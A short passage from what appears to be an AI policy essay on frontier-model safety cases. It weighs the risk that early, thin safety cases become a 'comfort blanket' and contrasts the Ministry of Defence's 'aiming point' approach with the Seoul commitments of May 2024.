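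Thin safety cases might still have been useful. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should start writing safety cases before the method is settled, because the method will improve with practice, but that nobody should rely on the early ones. That would have worked only if people had resisted relying on them. Haddon-Cave's comparison of safety cases to a "comfort blanket" suggests that many would not have resisted, and a company under pressure to release a model would have had a strong incentive to present an early safety case as proof that the model was safe.

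In a cover note to its AI directive, the Ministry of Defence calls the rules in many ways an "aiming point" and tells teams that can't yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments could have promised something similar, such as a written safety argument for each model that reached a threshold, with its gaps marked. But in May 2024 no government had the power to check on the companies as the ministry can check on its own teams.
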